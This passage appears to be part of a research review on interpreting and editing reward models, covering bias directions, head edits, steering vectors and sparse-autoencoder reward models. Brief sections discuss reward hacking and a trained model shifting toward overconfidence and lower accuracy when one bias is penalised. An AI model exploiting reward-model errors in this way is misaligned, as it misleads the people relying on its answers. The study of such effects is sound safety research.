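### How many directions one attribute needs

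Fein and colleagues also checked whether each bias lies along one direction, using a procedure from *Null It Out* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of embeddings, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. If one direction held nearly all the linear information, the second classifier should have an AUROC near 0.5. The table gives the range over the five reward models:

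| Groups compared | AUROC of first classifier | AUROC of second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedging | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Position | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Writing style of particular language models | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Harmful and useful agreement | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

Removing one direction eliminated almost all of the signal for hedging and position. The same was true for length in some models, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B still had an AUROC of 0.770 for length after the removal, so it seems to encode length along more than one direction.

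The last row compares two kinds of agreement, not agreement with disagreement. In most models the first classifier barely separated the two kinds, which explains why a single linear edit could not remove one and keep the other. That failure is not evidence that agreement itself is spread over many directions.

Style is the least settled case. All five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pair of models. Fein and colleagues argue that a linear fix cannot work because style is mixed with content. Their classifier results do not clearly support this, since the results for style overlap with those for position before removal and are only slightly higher afterward. They also report no results for a reward model with a style direction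 removed.

Even when removing one direction is enough, the model may not give the attribute its own axis. *LEACE* proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have equal average embeddings. For two groups, removing the direction between the averages always makes them equal, however many directions the attribute affects. *Null It Out* needed repeated rounds because each classifier's direction may capture only part of the difference between the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean-difference projection removed gender from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of that method. The number of directions needed therefore depends partly on how the analyst chooses them.

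Rankings can also be biased when average scores are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For example, if short answers always score 0, and long answers score 1 three times in four and −3 otherwise, both groups average 0 but the long answer wins 75% of comparisons. Developers use reward models largely to rank answers, so they should also test rankings after a removal that closes the average gap.

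### Directions for flawed answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edited the head instead of the embeddings and removed several directions at once. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini produced the flawed answer by rewriting a sound one with the same length and structure but one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat.

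For each of eight reward models, the team chose the three or four legal categories on which the model did worst. Within each category they kept the training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer, and averaged the differences from sound to flawed. These averages overlap, so the team found perpendicular axes for the subspace they span. If P is the matrix that projects onto that subspace, the new head is

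w − αPw

Liu and colleagues report that this edit raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points, although the rows of their results table average 24.0. The edit also outperformed fine-tuning on a mix of the same training pairs and general ones. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy on the other categories rose in all eight models, but in the table it rose in five and fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points in three.

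The team tuned α separately for each model and chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, all above 1, the value that removes the subspace. With α = 2.50, the head's component in the subspace becomes −1.5 times what it was, so the edited model penalises the flaws it used to reward. The gains therefore combine the effects of removing the directions and reversing them.

The directions are also estimated from few examples, about nine pairs per category on average and sometimes only three. Choosing the pairs that a model gets wrong guarantees that their average difference has a positive dot product with w. Liu and colleagues find that this selection raises the average cosine with the head from −0.05 to 0.24 and take the increase as a sign that the selection isolates what the model rewards, but it would give a positive cosine for any head, even a random one. They did not compare their subspaces with random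 ones of the same size.

One ablation by Liu and colleagues seems to bear on whether an attribute has a single axis. They split each flaw direction into two perpendicular parts, one along a style direction, which runs from short, sound answers to long, sound ones, and the remainder. On average, removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points, removing only the remainders raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole flaw directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, arises from several interacting directions.

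A single direction can produce the same pattern. Suppose the flawed answer differs from the sound one by (0.6, 0.8, −0.5), where the coordinates are style, a property specific to the flaw, and quality, and let w = (1, 1, 1):

| Removed from the head | Flawed answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| Style, (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 |
| Flaw-specific property, (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |
| The single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.5 |

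Removing the combined direction changes which answer wins, but removing either of its two parts alone does not. The ablation tests parts of a single direction for each category, and the method uses several directions because it targets several categories. Neither the ablation nor the use of several directions tests whether a single attribute needs more than one.

If an attribute lies between two principal components, which are perpendicular, removing either one may leave the rankings almost unchanged. An analyst who tested the components one at a time could then wrongly conclude that the reward model ignores the attribute.

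### What happens when a model trains on the edited reward

Neither project trained a language model on the edited rewards. This matters because length, confidence and sycophancy are correlated in real answers, so when a reward model stops rewarding one of them, training can push the language model towards another (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

They demonstrated this with a length penalty, which is a simpler edit than a projection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a Skywork reward model, with and without the penalty, using four random seeds each. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

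Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the language model produces after training, which may not resemble the test answers. The steady 70% on RewardBench 2 therefore cannot show that removing a direction is safe. They recommend generating answers under the edited reward and measuring their length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality.

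### Adding concept vectors

Nadaf intervened in the opposite way, adding a concept vector v to the last token's internal vector in amounts from −2 to 2 and recording the reward. For the Skywork model, the results formed almost perfectly straight lines. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. The table adds the ratio of each line's slope to the concept's cosine with the reward head:

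| Concept | Cosine with the head | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The ratio of slope to cosine is nearly constant across concepts, as expected for a linear head. Adding αv to the final embedding changes the score by α(w·v), whether or not v represents anything meaningful. Since v has length one, the slope w·v is |w| times the cosine of the angle between w and v, so dividing by that cosine gives |w| for every concept.

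This explanation assumes that Nadaf added the vectors at the last layer, which is the library's default, but Nadaf does not state which layer these results used. Only a normalisation step separates the last layer from the head. That step is close to linear for small changes and could account for the small variation in the ratio. If Nadaf had added the vectors much earlier, the later layers would have transformed each concept differently, and we would not expect the ratio to stay constant. The straight lines therefore probably provide little information beyond the cosines.

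In ArmoRM the ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. This is not surprising, because the cosines for ArmoRM use only an average direction.

### Changing earlier layers

Nadaf's comparison of contributions with swaps, described earlier, does make the network compute the consequences of a change. But the low average rank correlations come from only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, rather than the roughly 695 pairs Nadaf used for other measurements. The six individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125, so the averages are imprecise.

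In the Skywork helpfulness pair, a last-layer component contributed most to the score difference, at 5.6 points, but swapping its activity between the answers had almost no effect. Swapping the corresponding first-layer component changed the difference by 30.3 points. Nadaf suggests that other pathways can compensate for a change to a late component but not for a disrupted early one.

The swapping method may also contribute, because it copies activity position by position even where the two answers contain different words. An early swap can therefore give the network a mix of activity that no real text would produce. The change of 30.3 points is almost five times the average score difference for helpfulness pairs, so the swap seems more likely to have disrupted the network than to have transferred a preference. The library includes a check for such abnormal activity, but Nadaf reports no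 results from it for these pairs.

Deleting a direction from the final embedding changes the score difference by exactly the amount that direction contributed, so its contribution and effect always match. The two can differ in the computation that produces the embedding, which editing the head does not change.

### Intervening on principal components

The published work on principal components does not include an intervention on a reward model. Luo and colleagues varied the number of component heads and the number of labelled pairs, but did not remove a component from a trained head. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) interprets 32 principal components from a network trained to predict a language model's preferences, but does not describe changing them.

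The closest precedents come from language models. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied only the leading principal components of a preference-trained model's activations into the original model. Related tests used randomised activations as a control. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns which principal components to swap between two inputs so that the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. The second design would transfer well to reward models.

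As a first experiment, researchers could delete one component at a time from a trained reward head, replacing its weight vector w with w − (w·u)u, where u is the component's unit vector. They would name each component beforehand from one set of texts, then test the name on new pairs that differ in a single attribute. If a component is correctly named "humour", deleting it should shrink the score gap between funny and plain versions of an answer much more than the gaps for other attributes. They should compare score gaps as well as rankings, since a partial removal can change the gaps without changing any ranking.

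The main control would again be random rotations of the axes within the same subspace, matched for their influence on the score. A component contributes (w·u)²v to the variance of the score differences, where w is the reward head's weight vector, u is the component's unit direction and v is its variance. Deleting a mean-difference direction built from labelled examples would show how selective a deletion can be. The components have a technical advantage when an attribute's average difference lies exactly along a principal component of the embeddings, because the perpendicular projection is then the same as the least damaging edit from *LEACE*.

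In a second experiment, researchers would find principal components at an earlier layer and swap one coordinate between two versions of an answer, such as a funny one and a plain one. If the component represents humour, the swap should change the score by about as much as rewriting the text does. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an intervention can change a model's behaviour without identifying how the model normally produces it. The researchers should therefore check that the swapped activations resemble those of real texts and that swaps along rotated axes do not work as well.

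## Sparse dictionaries and labelled attributes as other choices of axes

Principal component analysis makes its axes perpendicular and orders them by variance, but neither rule makes an axis more likely to mean something. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes each embedding with as few nonzero numbers as possible. Researchers can also choose named attributes first and fit a direction to human ratings of each one. Both methods have been tried on preference data. Sparse features seem easier to name than principal components, but retraining an SAE often produces a different set of features. Labelled attributes avoid that problem but leave out anything nobody thought to label.

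### How sparsity picks the axes

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy its input. It takes an embedding φ and computes M numbers, where M is usually much larger than d:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·φ + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the embedding from those numbers:

φ̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The vectors dᵢ have length one and are called dictionary entries, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i. In the standard version, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, training minimises the average of

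|φ − φ̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second is a penalty proportional to the total activation, so most activations end up at zero. A popular variant called TopK removes the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared online in 2024, applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, so that a small set of active features accounts for the model's activity at each token.

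The three-spoke plane described earlier shows that the sparsity penalty can determine the axes where variance cannot. Suppose each answer has one unit of exactly one of the three attributes. A dictionary made of the three spokes reconstructs every answer exactly, with a penalty of 1 per answer. Two perpendicular axes and their negatives also do so, but their average penalty is at least 1.24, however they are rotated. An SAE also has separate vectors for reading a feature (eᵢ) and adding it (dᵢ), which the 60-degree example required and an orthonormal basis does not allow.

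The same penalty can merge attributes that a reader would want to keep separate. Suppose jokes and informal wording have perpendicular directions but always occur together in equal amounts. For an answer with one unit of each, the penalty is 2 with separate entries but √2, or about 1.41, with a single entry halfway between them. If they only sometimes occur together, adding a third entry for the combination still lowers the penalty, provided the dictionary has room. Sparsity is therefore also a convention, although a more plausible one than perpendicularity when most texts lack most attributes.

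### Splitting a score over the dictionary

If a reward head w reads the same embedding, its score splits over the dictionary entries:

w·φ = w·b + f₁(w·d₁) + … + f_M(w·d_M) + w·(φ − φ̂)

Each active feature adds its activation times a fixed weight, w·dᵢ, to the score. The constant w·b cancels when we compare two answers. The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary misses. It can be large even when the reconstruction is good, because training penalises the length of the error while the score depends on the error's component along w. As with an orthonormal basis, the equation holds for any dictionary, whether or not its features are meaningful.

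Smith and Brinkmann (2024) reported an early test in their post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They fitted a dictionary of about 32,000 entries at each of six layers, removed influential features and let the later layers recompute the reward, so their test goes beyond the algebra above. One feature responded to "No problem!" after "Thank you", and adding both phrases to a correct answer raised its reward. Several others responded to pieces of web addresses and lowered the reward. A reader of the post then searched the training data and found 940 pairs with a web address only in the rejected answer and 199 with one only in the preferred answer, so the reward model probably learned to penalize web addresses from this data.

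Removing these features narrowed the reward gaps but usually didn't close them. The dictionaries for later layers also reconstructed their input less accurately, and their features were harder to interpret. The final embedding, which is the input to a reward head, may therefore be hard to decompose with a sparse dictionary.

### Reward heads built on sparse features

Putting the reward head on the activations themselves eliminates the missing term, because the score is then exactly w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this design SARM in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They fitted an SAE to the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. They removed the layers above that one, froze the part of the SAE that computes the activations, and trained the head and the layers below on 80,000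 comparisons. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 192 of 65,536 features can be active for an answer.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork reward model built on a Llama of the same size, so reading the score through sparse features need not reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so fitting the SAE helped. But the choice of dictionary made little difference to accuracy. A smaller SARM scored between 62.5 and 63.9 with dictionaries from 8 to 32 times as wide as the embedding, which gives no reason to think any of them contains the right list of features.

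Training the lower layers also changes the activations that reach the frozen SAE, so a feature may no longer respond to the same things as when the SAE learned it. Zhang and colleagues were therefore right to name the features after this training, but their check was fairly weak. GPT-4o read texts that activated a feature, described what they had in common and rated their consistency from 1 to 5, without having to predict anything about new texts. Some of the published examples fit their names poorly. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", and the examples for "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions.

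They also tested whether they could control the model by multiplying one safety feature's weight by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and barely changed for other answers. Changing wᵢ can only affect answers on which feature i is active, so the experiment measures where the feature is active rather than what the network does with it. The result is still useful evidence of specificity, because they chose the feature on one benchmark and tested it on another.

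Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used existing SAEs for ordinary language models. For each dictionary entry, they compared how often it was active for preferred and for rejected answers, and kept the 128 entries that most favoured each side. They then projected the embedding onto these 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the projections into a score. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly with Gemma-2-9B on three test sets:

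| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto the 256 chosen entries | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole embedding | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions come within three points of the chosen ones, and the whole embedding does at least as well. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that sparse directions generalize better to new kinds of answers. Their evidence is that language models trained with help from SparseRM did slightly better, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points, than those trained with help from a reward model on the whole embedding.

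SparseRM doesn't really test sparse features as explanations. It projects an embedding onto dᵢ, which is different from computing fᵢ. In the 60-degree example, projecting onto the politeness direction gives the amount of politeness plus half the amount of caution. The 256 projections therefore mix overlapping features again, and each is usually nonzero. The method also never uses the features' names, since it chooses entries by frequency and judges them by accuracy.

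### Testing features by changing the training data

If a set of features really captures what teaches a reward model about safety, then it should be possible to use them to find the training pairs that matter most for safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tried this with two Llama reward models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They fitted an SAE with 16,384 features and ranked the features by

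sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected answers, and C stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 with the highest rating. As a check, people rated 500 randomly chosen features from the same texts. They gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale.

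The team next used the 32 features to score every training pair, reversed the labels on the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, and trained new reward models. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench after 5% of the labels had been reversed:

| How the team chose pairs to reverse | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
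| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

This is strong evidence that the features, as a group, track something specific to safety. Reversing pairs with large reward differences damaged everything, whereas reversing pairs selected with the safety features damaged safety and left chat intact. The opposite experiment, removing the lowest-scoring pairs, gave less clear results. The best of these improved safety by 1.9 and 1.6 points, but removing pairs at random moved the smaller model's score between 91.2 and 93.0.

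The experiment tests the sum of 32 features, so some of them could have the wrong names without affecting the result. Shi, Xie and colleagues also didn't compare their ranking with one based on a single safety direction, such as the average difference between safe and unsafe answers. That comparison would show whether the dictionary was needed.

### What a dataset can measure and what people prefer

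*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to DRM, because it also analyses the differences between two answers' embeddings. Movva, Milli and colleagues take 1,536-dimensional embeddings from a general text encoder and fit a separate SAE to each of seven preference datasets. Each SAE has only 32 features, of which four are active on average. Feature activations can be positive or negative, because an SAE restricted to positive activations learned the same attribute twice, once for each answer.

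They call the resulting features measurable preferences, meaning ways in which the two answers differ enough for a choice between them to reveal something. Labels play no part at this stage, and the team shuffles which answer comes first. Only afterwards do they ask which features people favour. For each feature value sⱼ they fit

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βⱼsⱼ + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. A feature with a clearly nonzero βⱼ is an expressed preference.

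DRM lacks this separation. Its components come from a covariance matrix that the labels barely affect, so a large component is at most a measurable preference. In the earlier example, length was more measurable than quality, but nobody preferred it. DRM relies on the labels only when it weights the heads, but people tend to call the components dimensions of preference before that step.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on who or what wrote the answers. Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but the answers came from different sources. PRISM's came from many models, and its features mostly concern tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and its features concern content, such as optimism or environmental issues. The principal components of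 the two datasets would presumably also differ, for reasons unrelated to what people want.

Expressed preferences also conflict between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while annotators for HH-RLHF preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt on HH-RLHF. DRM fits one set of axes to a mixture of many sources, and averaging across them can hide a feature that strongly affects preferences in each source but in opposite directions.

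Even a preference that annotators express may not reflect their values. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. These answers probably lost more often because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

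Movva and colleagues checked their names more thoroughly than the other SAE studies did:

- GPT-5 described each feature from five pairs with large values. GPT-5-mini, given only the description, then judged which answer in each of 300 other pairs had more of the attribute. The team kept a name if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values.
- Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. For 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.
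- Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features. They found all 47 clear and 41 helpful.
- The team reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. A reward model trained on the result scored 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Random guessing gives 25%.

The last test shows that the feature can be used to find labels that matter for training, much as in SAFER. But the features come from a general text encoder's embeddings of a dataset, so they do not show how any particular reward model represents refusals. They also explain only part of the choices. Predictions from the 32 features had an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The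 analysis leaves out questions with a correct answer, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

Named features may help fit personal preferences where less restricted methods failed. Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit from fitting individuals in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues adjusted only one weight per person in the same dataset, for paragraphs versus bulleted lists, and improved AUROC by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations per person. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, although most annotators strongly prefer lists. Estimating one weight per person takes much less data than estimating a direction, but it requires already knowing which feature's weight to adjust.

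### Principal components and sparse features compared

In one of the papers that made SAEs popular, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that sparse features in small language models received higher interpretability scores than principal components, independent components or random directions. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) later used the same four methods to study how language models store facts, such as the official language of a country.

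The comparison most relevant to DRM comes from Movva and colleagues, who replaced their SAE with the first 32 principal components of the same difference vectors and left the naming procedure unchanged. They also tried the 32 coordinates of the embedding with the most variance. The results are averages over seven datasets:

| Axes | Mean correlation between name and values | Names that passed, out of 32 | Distinct names that passed |
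|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Highest-variance coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Only about one in seven principal components got a name that predicted its values, even though a correlation of about 0.18 was enough to count as predictive with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features.

However, the scoring probably favours sparse features. Movva and colleagues test each name only on pairs where the feature is not zero. That is about one pair in eight, and these tend to be the pairs where the attribute is obvious. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so its name is tested on all pairs, including many with hardly any difference. Suppose a component follows a normal distribution, and the judge can see the attribute only in the most extreme eighth of pairs. If the judge guesses in the rest, the correlation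 is about 0.25 over all pairs but 0.98 over the extreme ones. If the judge answers "neither" instead, the correlation over all pairs is about 0.70, so the size of the bias depends on how the judge handles unclear cases. It would be fairer to test each component only on its own most extreme eighth of pairs.

This bias cannot explain why principal components did worse than raw coordinates, because both are almost never zero. A likelier explanation is that each component is a sum or contrast of several attributes, as in the politeness and caution example. For this encoder at least, principal components seem harder to name than raw coordinates.

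Other benchmarks are less favourable to SAEs. In AxBench, sparse features clearly beat principal components only when researchers used labelled texts to choose the features. A feature can also have a high interpretability score and a misleading name. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) wrote new texts to fit features' descriptions and counted how often the features activated. Eight features with description scores above 0.9 never activated, though for three of them the cause may have been how the texts began. A name can therefore accurately describe the texts that activate a feature but also fit many texts that don't.

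A stricter test is to rewrite the answers. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a language model why a reward model prefers one answer, then add the supposed reason to the losing answer and remove it from the winning one. A reason passes if the losing answer's score rises and the winning answer's score falls. GPT-4o's reasons passed 35–38% of the time, and those from models trained for the task passed 38–48%. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, 25% would pass. Plausible explanations of a reward are therefore often wrong, and names for SAE features or principal components should be tested the same way.

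### Different dictionaries from the same data

Unlike principal component analysis, SAE training starts from random weights, which affect the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in those starting weights. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. TopK SAEs, the type used in SARM and SAFER, were less stable than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to break up the space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

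The features that reappear seem to be more important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. In a synthetic example where the true features were known, separate SAEs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different features. Principal components with nearly equal variances behave the same way when the sample changes.

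Movva and colleagues also trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF and found that a typical feature in one had a close match in the other. However, they compared the features' descriptions, not their directions, and did not report how many features had a match. Several features in their examples are variations on refusing or avoiding a question, so a similar description would be easy to find even if the underlying directions differed. A dictionary of 32 features may well be more stable than one of 131,000, but descriptions alone can't establish that.

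The number of features is another arbitrary choice. A larger dictionary tends to split one feature into several, such as the separate features for parts of web addresses in Smith and Brinkmann's reward model. It can also cause absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, the share with distinct and accurate names fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and predictions of preference did not improve. But the number of distinct features rose, from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption. The penalty did not significantly change the features' interpretability scores, so these scores may not detect either problem well.

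Simple baselines also weaken the case for SAEs. As described earlier, partly random SAEs scored nearly as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help predict known properties of a text, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. They started with five standard methods, including logistic regression and regression on principal components, and then added classifiers built on SAE features. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on new data.

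With plenty of data, the SAE classifier was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. It gave no average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either, and logistic regression did better when some training labels were wrong. SAEs also often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar kinds of text, where Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to do well because a feature for the right concept should carry over. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight chosen features included one for scientific experiments, and dropping the less relevant features improved the result in another language.

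These results count against using SAEs to measure an attribute researchers can already name and label, because a direction fitted to the labels usually does better. The results matter less for finding attributes nobody had thought of, which is what Movva and colleagues used SAEs for and is also the main attraction of DRM.

### Fixing the names in advance

The supervised alternative starts with a list of attributes and collects ratings for each one. ArmoRM, the reward model whose averaged direction Nadaf compared with concept vectors, has 19 such attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. For each attribute k, its developers fitted a direction aₖ so that aₖ·φ predicts the ratings. A second small network reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

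r(x,y) = g₁(x)(a₁·φ) + … + g₁₉(x)(a₁₉·φ)

For any one prompt, this is an ordinary reward head. Unlike DRM's axes, these axes cannot be rotated without worsening the fit to the ratings, so the labels solve the identifiability problem, given enough varied data. The directions need not be perpendicular.

A concept-bottleneck reward model follows the same principle more strictly. It predicts a set of named concepts, then computes the reward from those predictions alone, so a person can inspect or correct each prediction before it affects the reward.

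The labels identify a direction that predicts ratings, and this direction may not match the attribute it is named after. If raters give well-written answers higher marks on every attribute, all the directions will partly measure good writing. Nadaf found large overlaps among ArmoRM's directions, which is consistent with this.

Leaving an attribute off the list can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose people value accuracy and humour equally, the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and the list includes only accuracy. Fitting people's overall judgements to accuracy alone then gives accuracy 1.5 times its true weight. The explanation looks complete, but accuracy's weight includes part of humour's effect. He et al. tested an existing method that explains rewards using attributes fixed in advance. Its explanations passed the rewriting test only 19–23% of the time, less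 often than GPT-4o's freely chosen reasons.

Rating every answer on several attributes is also expensive, and raters can disagree. Zhang and colleagues give both as reasons for building SARM. ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2 and SARM scored 73.6, but they were trained on different data, so the gap does not measure how much using named attributes lowers the score.

The table compares the methods by what they assume, what they can identify and how researchers have checked the names:

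| Method | Main assumption | What it identifies | Check on the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | Useful axes are perpendicular and have high variance | One set of axes, up to sign, if the variances differ | Accuracy on labelled pairs, with the best head chosen on the same pairs |
| SARM | A few features describe each answer | The reward for each feature in one dictionary | GPT-4o's rating of how consistent the activating texts are |
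| SAFER | Safety features differ in activity between preferred and rejected answers | A group of features related to safety | Agreement between GPT-4o and people; retraining on altered labels |
| SparseRM | Useful entries differ in frequency between preferred and rejected answers | A set of directions that predicts preference | None needed, as the method uses no names |
| Movva and colleagues | Two answers differ in only a few ways | How answers in a dataset vary, and which variations people favour | Prediction on other pairs; annotators' explanations; outside raters; retraining on altered labels |
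| ArmoRM and concept bottlenecks | The list of attributes covers what matters | Directions that predict ratings of each attribute | The ratings define the names |
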